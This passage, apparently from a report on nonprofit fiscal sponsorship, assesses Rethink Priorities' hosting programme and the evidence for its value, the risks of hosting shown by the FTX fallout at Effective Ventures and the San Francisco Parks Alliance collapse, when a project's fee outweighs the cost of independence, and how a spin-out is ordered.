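Rethink Priorities publishes running totals for its hosting programme, which began in July 2022. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile of the charity, includes earlier totals from about the end of 2023.

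| Total since the programme began | About end of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 71 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 15 |
| Hiring rounds completed | 7 | 16 |
| Project staff onboarded | 71 | 114 |
| Staff recruited directly by the hosting team | 42 | 42 |
| Visa applications (successful ones in 2025 total) | 20 | 32 |

By the end of 2025 the projects had also spent $19.7 million in direct costs, mostly from money that donors gave for them. This spending does not measure what hosting added. Together, the figures show that Rethink Priorities did a substantial amount of administrative work. The number of staff recruited directly looks out of date, since it did not change while the charity completed nine more hiring rounds.

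The programme has supported about one project for every 13 expressions of interest (7.7%). This only approximates an acceptance rate, because the form takes just five to ten minutes, some teams may have applied twice or changed their minds, and some projects may have joined by another route. Still, the programme appears to have become harder to enter. Between the two dates it received 124 more expressions of interest and added three projects, which is 2.4% of that number.

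#### Why Epoch and Apollo prove little

A host that accepts one applicant in 13 will probably choose promising ones, so its projects may outlast the ones it rejects even if hosting makes no difference. Suppose that 60% of projects with a committed funder survive for five years, compared with 10% of projects without one, and that hosting has no effect on either group. If a host accepts only funded projects, 60% of them will survive, compared with 10% of the unfunded applicants it rejects, and the difference will be due entirely to selection.

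Epoch was a strong candidate from the start, with a founding team of seven and advisers from Open Philanthropy and MIT. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* dates the first Open Philanthropy grant, for $1.96 million, to June 2022, a month before Rethink Priorities launched its hosting programme. In October 2026 Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. A good choice by the funder could explain Epoch's later success at least as well as good work by the host.

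Apollo also had Open Philanthropy's support within weeks of its launch, and its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn had been one of Epoch's original seven members. Apollo and Epoch therefore share a founder, a funder and a host, so their successes are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

Selection could also make a simple comparison of survival rates understate the benefit of hosting. Founders who are good at administration may decide that they don't need a host, which would leave hosts with teams that need more help. But hosts' entry requirements, especially the demand for likely funding, suggest that the bias is usually in their favour.

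#### What the testimonials add

The testimonials are most useful where they describe something the writer could observe directly. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that the hosting team had freed "hundreds of hours" and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without the team. Sevilla probably knew how much work the host had taken over, but may not have known what Epoch would have done if it had hired an operations manager instead.

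Sarah Pomeranz of Consultants for Impact, which helps consultants move into socially useful careers, made a much larger claim. Pomeranz attributed nearly 90% of the organisation's impact over a year to working on it full-time and expanding the team, and wrote that Rethink Priorities' sponsorship had made both possible. This figure measures the host's contribution only if no other sponsor could have made them possible and the organisation could not have set up its own charity. Evans did consider the alternatives, and thought Truthful AI would have spent considerable time on set-up or on finding another sponsor. But Truthful AI had come to Rethink Priorities from a different sponsor, so the move helped an existing project continue.

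All these people depended on the host when they worked with it, and the host chose which comments to publish. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* includes similar praise from its projects. The praise may be sincere, but a project that closed early or left unhappily is unlikely to appear on such a page.

### The comparison that is missing

A better test would compare hosted projects with similar ones that started independently at about the same time, with about the same team size and budget. A researcher could record how long each took to receive its first grant and hire its first employee, how much time the founders spent on administration, and whether the project was still doing useful work three years later.

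Projects that hosts turned away for lack of room would make another good comparison. Convergence Analysis tells applicants that "a no is often about capacity", so some of its rejected applicants may closely resemble those it accepted. Rethink Priorities has up to 180 expressions of interest that did not lead to support. It could ask those teams whether they went ahead, how long it took and whether they found another host.

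Outsiders would struggle to track how hosted projects fare from public records. Paris (2025) explains that a sponsor's tax return combines the finances of all its projects, so an early failure may leave no trace. The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally does not follow its grantees after a grant. Davis wrote in the review of 2025 that Rethink Priorities was developing a system to evaluate its own effects and planned to present results in 2026.

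New programmes could collect the data from the start. Kairos, which trains people for careers in AI safety, plans to open an incubator in early 2027 and expects good support to lower the "activation energy" that new projects need. If it receives more suitable applications than it can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and track both the accepted and rejected projects. With about a dozen projects in each group, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

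## What can go wrong, and when should a project leave?

A project under comprehensive sponsorship shares its host's lawsuits, debts and mistakes. It may also stay so long that leaving becomes hard. The first two cases below are crises at hosts. One host, Effective Ventures, housed several AI safety projects, and the other was a San Francisco parks charity that had nothing to do with AI.

### One donor's fraud can affect every project

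Effective Ventures consisted of two closely linked charities, one in the UK and one in the US. It started in 2011 as the Centre for Effective Altruism, the name under which it sponsored GovAI. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, including BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the careers service 80,000 Hours.

On 11 November 2022, one of its donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, filed for bankruptcy. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made, to repay its creditors. FTX's estate managers had to deal with the two charities rather than the hosted projects, because the projects had no separate legal existence. So even a project that had never taken FTX's money was part of a charity that might be sued to recover it.

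The charities settled for $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The UK charity returned $4,246,503 of this, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. That leaves $22,540,000 for the US charity. Effective Ventures said that all the money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with its original donor's support. If so, donors to other projects did not pay for the settlement.

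Effective Ventures also spent more than $750,000 on legal fees for an outside investigation and related work. For several weeks, staff of every project needed central approval to comment publicly on FTX, because one project's statement could create legal risk for the others. Some projects had also spent money in expectation of grants that FTX's foundation had promised but never paid, so they had in effect used up general funds that nobody had allocated to them.

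The Charity Commission concluded that Effective Ventures' UK trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. Two of the trustees had held roles in FTX's philanthropy, but the Commission found no evidence that this had led to unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's grants. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing. But the Commission also found that the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

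Effective Ventures tightened its controls by checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and requiring projects to keep money in reserve. Zach Robinson, who ran the US charity, doubted that even the new checks would have exposed the fraud at FTX. Separate legal entities offer stronger protection, because a claim against one project does not automatically extend to the others.

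In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become independent, which it expected to take one to two years. Most of the projects wanted to leave, they disagreed about how much risk to take, and the boards had too little time to supervise each one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes a grant to the project now called the Centre for Effective Altruism, payable to the project's own corporation. Robinson still thought sponsors had a role, and reported that some project leaders did not regret joining.

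### A host can spend its projects' money

A restricted fund may be only an entry in the host's accounts. If the host pools its cash and runs short, it can spend a project's money on its own bills while the project's statement still shows a healthy balance.

The San Francisco Parks Alliance did this before it closed in June 2025. It held money for more than 80 mostly volunteer-run groups that looked after parks and other public spaces. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney David Chiu and Controller Greg Wagner launch public integrity review* (2025) records that the charity had publicly acknowledged using donations for specific projects to pay for its general operations. The main figures come from different people and do not all measure the same thing:

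| Figure | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted money misspent | At least $3.8 million | The board chair, in emails to a donor |
| Total obligations, May 2025 | About $4.6 million | The board chair |
| Remaining assets, May 2025 | $1.6 million | The board chair |
| Owed to community groups, July 2025 | At least $5.4 million | A balance sheet that a former chief executive confirmed |
| Money the groups had raised and lost | More than $1.7 million | The groups |

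KQED (2025), a public broadcaster, reported the first three and the last, and Mission Local (2025), a local news site, reported the $5.4 million. That total probably includes debts to public bodies as well as volunteer groups. The city's parks department was owed more than $1 million, and the port was almost $2 million short on one park.

The groups learned of the problem late. Former leaders told a city hearing that they had discovered the crisis in May or June 2024, a year before the closure. They warned large donors first, and the former treasurer said they had feared that telling others would end all fundraising. Amanda Montez, a former programmes director, disputes that the problem was new. She told KQED that she had found evidence in 2017 that groups' money had been mixed with general funds and used as collateral for loans, and that managers had not taken her warnings seriously.

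The groups tried to leave the Parks Alliance too late. One asked to move its $103,000 to another nonprofit and learned that the money was unavailable, according to Pena (2025), in *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*. Another, Sutro Stewards, had close to $200,000 with the charity. KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance to Testify on Misuse of Millions* (2025) reports that the Parks Alliance was also the legal employer of a few groups' staff and laid them off.

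The charity then entered an assignment for the benefit of creditors, in which an insolvent organisation hands its assets to someone who sells them and pays its debts. Potrero View, a neighbourhood newspaper, reported that the city would have priority over the groups only for taxes, and that groups had to file their claims on time. If the $1.6 million were shared in proportion to claims, each creditor would get about 35 cents on the dollar with $4.6 million of claims, or 30 cents with $5.4 million. Sutro Stewards would recover roughly $60,000 to $70,000 of its $200,000. It could get less after taxes and winding-up costs, or more if the groups could establish a prior right to restricted donations.

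One collapse doesn't show how often hosts fail, but any host that pools its projects' cash could have the same problem. Founders can ask for the latest audit and a quarterly comparison of the host's cash with the total it owes its projects. A host that owes its projects $3 million but has only $2 million in cash and short-term investments should be able to explain the difference, which may be grants that funders have promised but not yet paid. Public tax returns arrive too late to replace this check. In June 2025, the Parks Alliance's most recent return covered 2023. A project can also ask its funders to pay in instalments, so that the host holds less of its money at any one time.

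### Unclear authority can delay an exit

Even a solvent, well-run host may be unsure who should decide a project's strategy, and outsiders may not know which organisation they are dealing with. These problems grow as the project hires people and adopts more of the host's systems.

Hive, an animal advocacy group, hosted Sentient Futures, then called AI for Animals, for about a year and a half before the project became independent. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* explains that Hive's leaders first leaned towards keeping it as a long-term programme. They changed their minds after consulting people who had seen both long-term sponsorship and spin-outs. These people consistently warned that sponsorship could become a heavy burden for a small charity, with lasting confusion about ownership, accountability and strategy. They also said that leaving would get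 harder with time.

The hardest part was making the decision and telling the other team. Both sides were emotionally attached to the project and worried about how supporters would react. Once they agreed, they wrote a shared transition plan and gave each task an owner and a deadline. They separated the two organisations' websites, email, files, passwords and bank accounts. Hive first used Model A, but switched to passing money on as grants while Sentient Futures waited for charity status.

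The process took about nine months, though the author thinks three to five would often be enough. Some funders had been unsure whether Hive and Sentient Futures were the same organisation, and Hive had made this worse by advertising the project's jobs under its own branding. The leader of Sentient Futures stayed on Hive's board, so the two organisations still overlap, as BERI and SFF did after they separated.

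The author advises projects to start separating as soon as their purpose clearly differs from their host's. This advice draws on one successful case, told mainly from the host's side, and is meant for charities that sponsor projects as a sideline. It applies less to a specialist such as Ashgro, which has staff and systems for hosting many projects. At any host, a written list of which decisions founders can make alone and which need the host's approval would remove some of the confusion.

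### Why some projects should stay

AI Impacts, which studies how advanced AI might develop, was hosted by MIRI in both 2018 and 2026. In 2018, AI Impacts spent about $90,000 and had two part-time employees, and MIRI reportedly administered its finances. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $351,000 for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity. These records show that a project can be useful to funders for years without its own charity, though they do not prove that the arrangement was continuous.

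An independent charity needs directors who will read its accounts, supervise its leader and deal with conflicts of interest. Good directors are hard to find, and a project with only two part-time researchers may have little for them to supervise. A temporary project may never need its own board.

A team that is unhappy with its host can move to another sponsor instead of becoming independent. Truthful AI changed sponsors when it joined Rethink Priorities.

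### When the fee costs more than independence

A percentage fee grows with the budget, while many of the costs of running a charity do not. There is therefore a budget above which independence becomes cheaper. The following annual costs are assumptions for a small US charity, not survey figures:

- half of an operations manager's time, including benefits: $55,000
- bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns: $20,000
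- an audit: $15,000
- legal advice and fundraising registrations: $10,000
- insurance: $5,000

The total is $105,000. If the host charges 14% of the money the project receives, the two options cost the same when 0.14 × *B* = $105,000, where *B* is the annual budget. This gives a break-even budget of $750,000. The answer changes a great deal with the fee and the cost of independence:

| Annual cost of independence | 7% fee | 10% fee | 14% fee |
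|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $714,000 | $500,000 | $357,000 |
| $105,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,050,000 | $750,000 |
| $200,000 | $2,857,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,429,000 |

These figures assume the cost of independence stays fixed, but a larger team needs more payroll work, recruitment and legal advice. If independence costs $105,000 plus 4% of the budget, the break-even at a 14% fee rises to $105,000 ÷ (0.14 − 0.04), or $1,050,000. At a 7% fee it rises to $3.5 million. If variable costs match or exceed the fee, independence never becomes cheaper.

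Leaving also has a one-off cost in legal work and staff time. If the host charges a 14% fee and independence has fixed costs of $105,000 a year, a project with an annual budget of $1 million would save $35,000 a year by leaving. A move that cost $70,000 would take two years to pay for itself.

On these assumptions, AI Impacts would be right to stay. A 14% fee on its 2026 grant would be about $49,000, less than half the cost of independence, although MIRI may charge a different rate. Larger projects can benefit from a cheap host too. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,019,000 for the project Dovetail, with Anti Entropy as the receiving charity. At Anti Entropy's advertised rate of 7%, the fee would be about $71,000.

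The decision to leave should not depend on cost alone. A project well below the break-even budget may need to leave if its host's finances look weak or their missions have diverged. A project well above that budget may stay because the host sponsors its employees' visas. A project that wants to raise money from investors will need a company, whatever its budget.

### The order of a spin-out

Some steps can overlap, but the order matters because each one makes the next possible:

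1. **Decision.** The founders and the host's board agree that the project will leave, set a target date and name someone on each side to manage the move.
2. **New entity and board.** The founders register the organisation, appoint directors and open a bank account. If someone from the host joins the board, the directors agree how that person will handle conflicts.
3. **Tax status.** The new organisation applies for charity status early, because the wait may be the longest part of the process. The Safe AI Forum had this status before its transfer began. A project that cannot wait can use Hive's solution and receive grants from the host in the meantime. If it is becoming a company, it will need to buy charitable assets at a fair price, as Apollo did.
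4. **Funder consent.** The host lists every restricted grant and its unspent balance, then asks each funder to approve the transfer where the grant terms require it. Funders redirect any future instalments to the new organisation.
5. **Staff.** Employees receive new contracts that cover pay, benefits and unused leave. Anyone whose visa depends on the host may need new sponsorship before changing employer.
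6. **Contracts and data.** Suppliers and landlords agree to the change of party, or the new organisation signs fresh contracts. The host transfers the project's intellectual property, web addresses and files. Both sides check whether privacy law or earlier promises limit the transfer of personal data.
7. **Money.** The host pays the outstanding bills, keeps an agreed reserve for late ones and transfers the rest.

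The timetable in *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* puts separating accounts and applying for charity status in the first three months, and the final payment in months three to five. Small administrative delays can add up. For example, the IRS may take one to two months to add a new charity to its public register, and some software companies will not give a nonprofit discount until the charity is listed.

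### Exit terms to agree at the start

Founders have the most bargaining power before they join, when they can still choose another host. The sponsorship agreement should settle the following:

- how much notice either side must give, and whether the host will run payroll until the move is complete
- which organisations can receive the project, and who pays for a valuation if it becomes a company
- who gets the name, website, software, research data and contact lists
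- when the host must transfer the remaining money, how much it can hold back and whether it can charge another fee on the transfer
- which organisation pays for claims that arise from work done before the exit
- whether the new organisation can hire the project's staff without restriction
- how often the host must show that it has enough cash to cover its projects' balances, and how quickly a project can leave if it does not
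- a date or budget at which both sides must review whether the project should stay, so that neither has to raise the subject unprompted
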